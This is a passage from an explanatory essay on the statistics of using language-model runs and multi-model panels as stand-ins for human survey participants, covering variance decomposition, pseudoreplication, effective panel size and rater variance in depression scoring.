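Psychologists usually divide such a difference by the standard deviation of the answers, which gives an effect size called Cohen's d. It was 0.78 for people and 9.25 for the model. The standard deviations in the two conditions were 0.89 and 1.34 for people, but 0.16 and 0.26 for the model's runs. Dividing the model's difference by the human standard deviation would give about 1.7. The model's ratings therefore differed about twice as much as people's, although its effect size was about twelve times as large.

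The 2026 simulations also inflated effects. Across five experiments, the demographic simulations overestimated people's effect sizes by a median factor of 8.2, and those with interviews and survey answers by 4.9. If the demographic simulations had 70 percent of the human spread in these experiments too, the narrower spread would inflate the effects by a factor of only about 1.4. Most of the excess would then come from the simulations reacting too strongly to the experimental conditions.

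### Variation between people and within them

If each person in a sample answers once, the answers contain both between-person and within-person variation. For a yes/no question, let pᵢ be the probability that person i says yes, and p̄ the average of these probabilities. The variance of the answers is then

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of pᵢ across people + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term on the right is the between-person part, and the second is the within-person part. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt have a counterpart only to the within-person part, because the same respondent answers every time.

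Suppose half the people in a town favour a new road and say yes with probability 0.95 whenever someone asks. The other half oppose it and say yes with probability 0.05. A model says yes with probability 0.8.

| Answers | Between-person variance | Within-respondent variance | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from each resident | 0.2025 | 0.0475 | 0.50 |
| Many from any one resident | None | 0.0475 | 0.905 |
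| Many runs of the model | None | 0.16 | 0.68 |

A thousand residents would split about 500 to 500, and a thousand runs of the model would split about 800 to 200. The model would look more consistent than the town, although it is less consistent than every resident.

A survey with one answer per person still gives a lower limit on people's consistency. Between-person variance can't be negative, so the average person's agreement with themselves is at least as high as the agreement between different people. If a model's runs agree less often than different people do, the model is less consistent than the average person would be with no memory of their earlier answers. If the runs agree more often, we can't tell from the survey which is more consistent.

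The GPT-3.5 data contain both cases. On whether one may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, the model's answer was yes in 36 percent of runs, so two runs would agree 54 percent of the time. Among people, 71 percent said yes, so two different people would agree 59 percent of the time. The model was therefore less consistent on this question than the average participant. On whether one may push a man in front of the trolley, the model's answer was no in every run, and 83 percent of people also said no. The runs agreed perfectly and two different people would agree 72 percent of the time, but these figures don't show how the model's consistency compares with an individual's.

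Ratings can also vary more across runs of one model than across people. In one condition of another study, respondents judged how intentionally a director had encouraged homosexual kissing. The standard deviation was 2.14 across runs and 1.87 across people, even though this model is known for its uniform answers.

### What the simulations of 1,052 people lack

The same split helps explain the figures of 70 and 87 percent. A retest correlation estimates the share of variance that comes from differences between people. On the ordered GSS scales, it was 0.76 for people and about 0.98 for the simulations that had both interviews and survey answers. If the total variance for people is set to 1, the total for those simulations is 0.87 squared, or about 0.76.

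| Source of answers | Between people or prompts | Within a person or prompt | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Simulations with interviews and survey answers | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Simulations with demographics | At most 0.49 | Not known | 0.49 |

On this estimate, the simulations with the most information differed from one another almost as much as real people do, but they lacked the variation within each person. The demographic simulations must also have lost much of the variation between people, since their total is well below 0.76.

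This calculation is rough because the 87 percent summarises many questions, including some without ordered scales, and because people's memory of their first answers raises their retest correlation. The simulations can also vary about as much as people do without differing from one another in the same ways. Their answers correlated at only 0.64 with those of the people they represented.

The older GPT-4o's answers varied almost as much as people's, even with demographic prompts. But its interview simulations also changed their answers between runs much more often than Opus 5.5's did. Some of GPT-4o's variation may therefore have been sampling noise rather than differences between the simulated people.

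### How much a thousand runs can show

In statistics, pseudoreplication means counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from separate units. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies the term to studies that treat a model's responses as independent participants. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), fresh runs of one model may be independent draws from its answer distribution, but they share the same weights and training, so they aren't independent in the way that different people are.

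*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the statistician Leslie Kish's general formula for this problem, which also arose with the annotators who each labelled 20 texts. If answers come in clusters of n and correlate at ρ within a cluster, the variance of their average grows by a factor of

1 + ρ(n − 1)

Suppose a researcher uses a single prompt to learn how a model answers across many possible prompts. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation, ρ, of 0.1, a thousand runs provide about as much information as ten independent answers, and more runs can't raise this number above 1/ρ, which is ten. In the question about politics, the order of the options determined nearly every answer, so ρ was close to 1. A thousand runs in one order therefore gave little more information than one run about how the model would answer in the other order.

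### A consistency score within each respondent

Economists have a test of consistency that doesn't penalise people for having different tastes. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used it to compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with 347 Americans. In each of 25 rounds, a respondent divided 100 points between two goods, such as meat and tomatoes, at prices that changed from round to round. In other sets of 25 rounds, the choice was between two risky assets, between money now and money in a month, or between money for oneself and money for a stranger.

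If a respondent chooses one combination of goods when another costs no more, they reveal that they like the chosen one at least as much. If the other is cheaper, they must like the chosen one better. A respondent breaks the generalised axiom of revealed preference if their choices imply both that they like A at least as much as B and that they like B better than A. The first preference may also follow from a chain of several choices.

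Suppose meat costs 1 point per kilogram and tomatoes cost 2, and someone buys 20 kg of meat and 40 kg of tomatoes. The prices then switch, and they buy 40 kg of meat and 20 kg of tomatoes.

1. Each purchase costs the full 100 points.
2. At the first prices, the second combination would have cost only 40 + 2 × 20 = 80 points, so the person must prefer the first combination.
3. At the second prices, the first combination would have cost only 2 × 20 + 40 = 80 points, so the person must prefer the second.

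The score, called the critical cost efficiency index, measures how serious the contradiction is. It is the largest fraction to which one can shrink the budgets before comparing combinations without finding a contradiction. Here it is 0.8, because with less than 80 points neither rejected combination would have been affordable. A respondent with no contradictions scores 1. (As *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes, the score can also be 1 despite a contradiction if two combinations cost exactly the same.)

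Someone who spends everything on meat and someone who spends everything on tomatoes both score 1. The average score of a human sample therefore reflects contradictions within each person's choices, not differences between people. Respondents also see different prices in each round, so they can't raise their score by repeating a remembered answer.

Each set of 25 rounds ran 100 times on GPT at a temperature of 0. The model's average scores ranged from 0.997 to 0.999 and people's from 0.963 to 0.985. Chen and colleagues then changed how they stated the prices, from the amount that one point buys to the number of points that one unit costs. In a third version, respondents chose from 11 ready-made combinations. These are the averages over all four kinds of decision, with the last two human figures worked out from the study's regressions:

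| Version | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per point | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Points per unit | 0.947 | 0.844 |
| Eleven options | 0.965 | 0.851 |

People did worse than GPT on the original version and better on the other two. The researchers gave people and GPT the same changes, so this is also a matched comparison of how the changes affected them, although different people saw each version.

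The score does not fully show why GPT was consistent. The researchers asked the model its 25 questions in one uninterrupted series, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones. People also answered in a series, but they made 100 decisions in about 40 minutes and may have become tired.

A simple rule can also produce a perfect score. The preferences that Chen and colleagues estimated for GPT are close to those of someone who divides the points in proportion to how much of each good a point buys. If a point buys twice as much meat as tomatoes, that person spends two-thirds of the points on meat. A rule like this could explain why GPT's choices were so orderly in all four settings, and why stating the prices differently made them less orderly.

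The test also doesn't measure whether someone would give the same answer again. Respondents who see the same prices twice and divide their points differently don't contradict themselves, because both combinations cost 100 points. Someone may therefore score as perfectly consistent on the economic test but completely inconsistent on a test-retest comparison.

### Can one model stand for a population?

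The best argument for treating runs as participants is that a model learned from text by very many people, so it may represent a population rather than a person. Suppose its probability of saying yes to a question equals the share of people who would say yes. One run would then be statistically the same as asking one random person, and a thousand runs the same as surveying a thousand people. Disagreement between runs would be a sign of accuracy rather than inconsistency.

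This idea has some support. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers reproduced the answer distributions of human subgroups by giving models social backgrounds. Even a critical article, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), grants that models' answers match people's in various experiments.

The GPT-3.5 runs failed the simplest test, because their answer distributions were often nothing like those of people. But a model could match people's answer distributions on every question and still not represent a population, because the answers within each run would also have to fit together like those of one person.

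Many Labs 2 asked people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. Across people, the two answers correlated at 0.38 or 0.44, depending on which question came first. Across GPT-3.5 runs, the correlations were −0.49 and −0.45, so runs with higher ratings for relationship satisfaction tended to have lower ratings for life satisfaction.

The runs that called themselves liberal or conservative didn't resemble two political groups either. In an earlier survey, conservatives rated the relevance of purity to moral judgements at 2.88 on average and liberals at 1.44. The "conservative" runs averaged 3.07 and the "liberal" runs 2.88.

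Chen and colleagues ran a calculation that tests the idea more directly, though they used it to check their method. They created artificial respondents, each with 25 choices drawn at random from all the real respondents' choices. These mixed choices should contradict each other often if they come from people with different tastes, and rarely if they come from repeated runs of one respondent. The table shows how many sets of choices contained a contradiction.

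| Decisions | People, own choices | People, mixed | GPT runs, own choices | GPT runs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 39% | 95% | 5% | 8% |
| Now or later | 21% | 97% | 11% | 26% |
| Self or other | 48% | 99.8% | 19% | 26% |
| Food | 57% | 99.8% | 8% | 9% |

The runs were nearly interchangeable, especially for risk and food, whereas almost every mixture of different people's choices contained contradictions. By this measure, the hundred runs were much more like one respondent tested a hundred times than like a hundred participants. Telling the model to act as a young child, an elderly person or a member of a particular ethnic group didn't significantly change its estimated preferences.

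These tests used old models and gave them little or no information about whom to represent. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, each prompt describes a different person, but demographics alone still do little to tell people apart. For 200 participants, simulations given only demographics matched the real person's answers 61 percent of the time and matched the answers of a simulation with no personal information 75 percent of the time. Simulations given interviews and survey answers matched the real person 73 percent of the time and the simulation with no personal information 64 percent of the time. A detailed prompt can therefore be treated as one participant, and the variation across repeated runs of that prompt as variation within that participant.

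A demographic prompt describes a group of people, such as conservative women aged 50, who differ from one another. Runs of the same prompt should therefore vary more than one person's answers do, but nobody knows by how much. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compares models with people described by age, sex and political position. People with the same profile usually received different questions, so their answers can't be used to measure how much they would differ on the same questions. Measuring that would require several people with identical profiles to answer the same questions repeatedly.

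## Panels of models compared with panels of people

Repeated runs of one model behave like one respondent tested many times, so a researcher who wants a counterpart to a human sample might use a panel of different models. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) combined the forecasts of 12 models on 31 yes/no questions and found that they rivalled the combined forecasts of 925 people in accuracy. But accuracy doesn't show how many separate opinions a panel contains, because twelve copies of one excellent forecaster would also be accurate.

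### Why extra judges can add little

A panel's average tends to beat a single member's answer because the members' errors partly cancel out. But shared errors don't cancel, so Kish's formula applies to judges as it does to runs. If the errors of any two of k judges correlate at ρ, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

effective panel size = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, five judges are worth only 1.7 independent ones, and no panel is worth more than two.

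*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, and any answer that differed from the majority answer of 100 people counted as an error. On the main task, the models' errors correlated at 0.39, which gives the panel an effective size of 2.2. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model.

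Even nine independent people wouldn't count as nine votes by this measure, because some items divide people more than others. Suppose 5 percent of people depart from the majority on half of the items and 45 percent do so on the other half. Two people's errors then correlate at 0.21, although neither knows what the other answered. With that correlation, the formula gives nine people an effective size of 3.3. Kohli's effective sizes on three tasks are 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 for people, and 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5 for the models. The models' errors overlap more than people's, but the gap is narrower than "nine judges, two votes" suggests.

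### Thirty-two models and a hundred people

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared models directly with randomly drawn human answers. It used 1,000 items from each of three tasks in ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels per item. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, a judge picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two observations. The 32 models came from ten companies, and each answered every item once at a requested temperature of 0.

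One measure expresses the panel's distance from people's answers as a number of people:

1. Take the share of people who chose each label, for example 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
2. Subtract these from the models' shares, square the differences and add them up. If all 32 models chose the first label, the error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26.
3. Work out the same error for people drawn at random. For one person it averages 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, which is also the chance that two people disagree. For m people it averages 0.54/m.
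4. Find the m at which the two errors are equal. Here it is 0.54 / 0.26, so the panel is worth about 2.1 people.

The study averages both errors over all items before dividing.

Li, Yu and Li measured diversity separately, by comparing how models depart from people's shares. If a model picks the second label in this example, its departures are −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1. For each pair of models, they calculated how similar these departures were over all items, from 1 for the same pattern to −1 for opposite patterns, then averaged the squares of these similarities. They used that average in place of ρ in the formula for effective panel size. On MNLI it was 0.212, which gives an effective size of 32 / (1 + 31 × 0.212) = 4.2. They then simulated panels of people to find how many people would be equally diverse, and got nearly the same number.

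The table also includes a check on 1,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. This check used a somewhat different set of 32 models.

| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, from correlated errors | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| People at the same distance from human answers | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| People with the same diversity | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

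Diversity gives the highest figures partly because it ignores whether the models' departures cancel out. Suppose people split evenly between two labels on every item. In one panel of four, models 1 and 2 always agree with each other, as do models 3 and 4, and the two pairs agree on half of the items. In a second panel, model 2 always contradicts model 1, and model 4 always contradicts model 3. The first panel is unanimous on half of the items, while the second splits two against two on every item, matching the even split among people. Both panels get the same diversity score because the measure squares the correlations between models, so a correlation of −1 counts the same as 1. Distance from human answers is the better guide for a researcher who wants to replace a human sample.

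The study's totals also show how that distance changes with the size of a randomly chosen panel. These are the equivalent numbers of people:

| Models in the panel | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 32 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The last row assumes that further models would resemble the first 32. Choosing panel members carefully helps more than adding more. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models. Replacing up to two members raised the diversity score by 25 to 56 percent and slightly improved accuracy. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new items.

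None of these numbers is a literal count of opinions. On an item where people split 90 to 10, a single model that gives the majority answer is worth nine people, because its error is 0.02 and a random person's error averages 0.18. One model run 32 times would be worth 32 people if its answer distribution matched people's exactly. Similarity between models may therefore not be the only cause of the low totals. At temperature 0, 32 models that each lean 60 to 40 towards the same label will all give that label. Nobody has repeated the comparison with sampled answers.

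### How many people it takes to match one model

In *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Trott (2024) asked how many people's ratings a researcher must average to do as well as one model. GPT-4 rated English words for how concrete they are, how positive they are, and how much their form resembles their meaning. It also rated how closely two uses of a word are related, such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Trott correlated these ratings with published human averages, then recruited new people to rate the same items and correlated their average ratings with the published ones, in groups of one, two, and so on. The "number needed to beat", the group size at which people match GPT-4, was above 1 in all four datasets but as low as 2 in some.

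Small groups catch up quickly because averaging removes much of what is peculiar to each person. Suppose one person's ratings correlate at 0.6 with the average of a very large population, and people's departures from that average are unrelated. The average of m people then correlates with it at

0.6 × √(m / (1 + 0.36(m − 1)))

which is 0.73 for two people, 0.79 for three and 0.83 for four. A model that correlated at 0.80 would have a number needed to beat of four.

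This measures how closely a rater follows the average, not how consistent the rater is. Someone with unusual but perfectly steady views scores badly, while a model that rates everything two points too high is not penalized, because correlation ignores the shift. Trott also found that combining GPT-4's ratings with people's worked better than using either alone. By the formula for correlated errors, this suggests that GPT-4's errors overlapped only partly with people's, so adding one model may improve a human panel more than it would improve a panel of other models.

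### Dividing scores between participants and raters

Numerical scores make it possible to distinguish a model that is always too severe from one that ranks cases differently, which the judge studies can't do with labels such as "contradiction". *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) had models read transcripts of 189 interviews and fill in an eight-item depression questionnaire for each participant. Total scores run from 0 to 24, and 10 or more counts as a positive screen. The participants had filled in the same questionnaire before the interview.

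Lin treated each combination of choices as a rater. Eleven open models, five wordings, three answer formats and two versions of the transcript (the participant's words alone or the whole conversation) make 330 raters. The full study had 880 raters, some of which used cruder ways of turning the model's probabilities into a score.

Generalizability analysis, which psychologists developed for human raters, divides the variance of the scores among these sources. Suppose rater A gives two participants 4 and 8, and rater B gives them 10 and 14. The participants differ by 4 points, the raters differ by 6, and there is no interaction, because both raters see the same difference. If B had given 14 and 10 instead, the raters would disagree about who is more depressed, and that part of the variance would be an interaction between participant and rater. Every rater scored every participant, so Lin could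 estimate each part separately:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Participant | 10.5% |
| Participant × model | 8.1% |
| Other interactions with the participant | 12.8% |
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model × answer format | 15.8% |
| Wording | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| Other differences between raters | 9.2% |

The choice of model mattered nearly three times as much as stable differences between participants. In 86 new interviews, the shares were 26.2 and 13.0 percent. The ratio depends on which raters Lin included, and some were poor. For example, the smallest Llama model typically flagged 99 percent of participants. Among raters that used a single neutral wording, format and transcript version, the ratio was still 3.0. The models had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so larger current models might differ less.

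Much of this variance comes from raters being generally severe or lenient, which doesn't affect how they rank people. Lin therefore reports two coefficients. For rankings,

coefficient = participant variance / (participant variance + interactions with the participant)

For the scores themselves, the ratio's denominator also includes the differences between raters. Averaging over several models or wordings divides the error from each source by the number averaged. With the two transcript versions averaged, a single model, wording and format gives a ratio of 0.37 for rankings and 0.11 for the scores themselves. Averaging over all models, wordings and formats raises these to 0.85 and 0.55.

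A panel of models can look far more useful here than in the ChaosNLI studies, but the coefficient for rankings doesn't separate shared errors from real differences between participants. If all the models misread a talkative participant as depressed, the shared mistake counts as a real feature of that participant. In the ChaosNLI studies, it would count as a correlated error. Averages over all 330 raters explained only 53 percent of the variance in participants' own questionnaire scores. When Lin had accurate raters each flag the same number of people, two raters differed on 18 percent of participants, but a rater and the questionnaire differed on 24 percent. The questionnaire isn't a diagnosis, so part of that gap may come from error in the questionnaire.

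### Which kind of consistency tracks accuracy

Lin also tested whether consistent raters were more accurate. Lin measured accuracy as the chance that a rater gives a higher score to someone who screened positive on the questionnaire than to someone who screened negative.

Internal consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha, is high when participants who score high on one symptom also score high on the others. The median alpha was 0.91, which psychologists would normally consider excellent, but across raters alpha had almost no relation to accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.02, and −0.06 in the new interviews). A model that forms one overall impression of a participant and scores all eight symptoms from it gets a high alpha whether or not the impression is right. Among raters built on the same model, alpha was moderately related to accuracy (0.51 and 0.34).

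A rater's agreement across rewordings is the correlation between its scores and those of the same model and format under the other four wordings. This agreement correlated with accuracy at 0.71 and 0.67 in the two sets of interviews. The expected correlation between two sampled runs also tracked accuracy (0.76 in the main set). These checks are better at identifying bad raters than at finding the best one. In the new interviews, choosing the setup with the highest agreement across rewordings beat the default, which used the questionnaire's own wording and digits as answers, for only five of eleven models.

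### What counts as one respondent

The same scores make language models look very consistent or very inconsistent, depending on the unit of comparison. Lin's variance estimates imply these typical differences (root mean square) between two scores:

| What differs between the two scores | Typical difference |
|---|---|
| The participant, with the same rater | 3.8 points |
| The wording, for the same participant | 3.1 points |
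| The answer format, for the same participant | 4.1 points |
| The model, for the same participant | 5.8 points |
| The whole rater, for the same participant | 6.4 points |

An identical rerun would differ by a tiny fraction of a point in most cases, because Lin calculated scores from the models' probabilities instead of sampling answers. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so there are no human scores to compare with the models' scores.

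Each unit suits a different question and needs a different human benchmark:

| Unit | Question | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A run | Does this system repeat its answer? | One person on one occasion |
| A model with a given prompt | Would another setup judge this case differently? | One person with one set of instructions |
| A model averaged over prompts | Do models differ once the wording averages out? | One person averaged over several questionnaires |
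| A model family | Do companies' training methods lead to different judgements? | People who trained together |

Lin recalls a study that corresponds to the last row, in which American and British psychiatrists watched the same videotaped interviews in 1971 and disagreed. Comparing their disagreement with the differences between two runs of one model would be as misleading as comparing one psychiatrist's retest with the differences between two rival companies' models.

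A researcher can also overstate the size of a panel by counting judges that aren't separate. Redman, who uses models to estimate weights and prices from images, distinguishes between the diversity gained by sampling one model repeatedly and the diversity between models. Changing the prompt doesn't reliably create a new judge either. When Li, Yu and Li reordered the answer options, models changed some of their labels, but in 86 of 91 cases the new answers were still more closely related to how the other models differed from people than they would have been if the changes had been independent.

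### What a set of models could be a sample of

A survey of 1,000 adults can represent a country because a researcher can draw people at random from a population that exists independently of the survey. The population that a set of models represents is much less clear. It could be every model now available, the models people use, or all the models that companies might have trained. Generalizability analysis treats the models as random draws from some larger set, but Lin chose the eleven models because they were already on the workstation. Four came from Alibaba and three from Meta, and the one from DeepSeek was a retrained Alibaba model. When Lin left out one developer at a time, the ratio of model variance to participant variance ranged from 1.9 to 6.3.

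The results from the 32-judge panel were steadier. Replacing six of its models changed the equivalent numbers of people by at most 3.3 percent, though the other 26 models stayed the same. The panel also includes closely related models, such as four successive versions of Zhipu's GLM-5.

Picking one model per company adds little diversity to a panel. Li, Yu and Li compared random panels of nine models with panels of nine that had no two models from the same company. With one model per company, the median diversity score stayed at 3.38 on MNLI, and rose only from 4.51 to 4.62 on SNLI and from 4.47 to 4.58 on AlphaNLI. Models from different companies must therefore have a good deal in common. Overlapping training text is an obvious candidate, but the models may also interpret the task in the same way. When all nine of Kohli's models were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction",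 although people favoured that label on only 16.5 percent of items. The 32-judge study's prompt doesn't define the word, and models may apply it more strictly than the annotators did.

People aren't independent either, since they share languages, schools and newspapers. But *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 questions, notes that people in human crowds have much more varied backgrounds and expertise. Researchers can also compare a human sample with a census on known characteristics such as age and region, while no census of models exists.

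The models people use are probably the easiest of these populations to define. A researcher could weight each model by its share of use and sample its answers under the settings users get. The answers would then vary both within and between models, just as answers from a human sample vary within and between people. The results would describe AI systems as people encountered them in a particular month, and a new model release could change those results.
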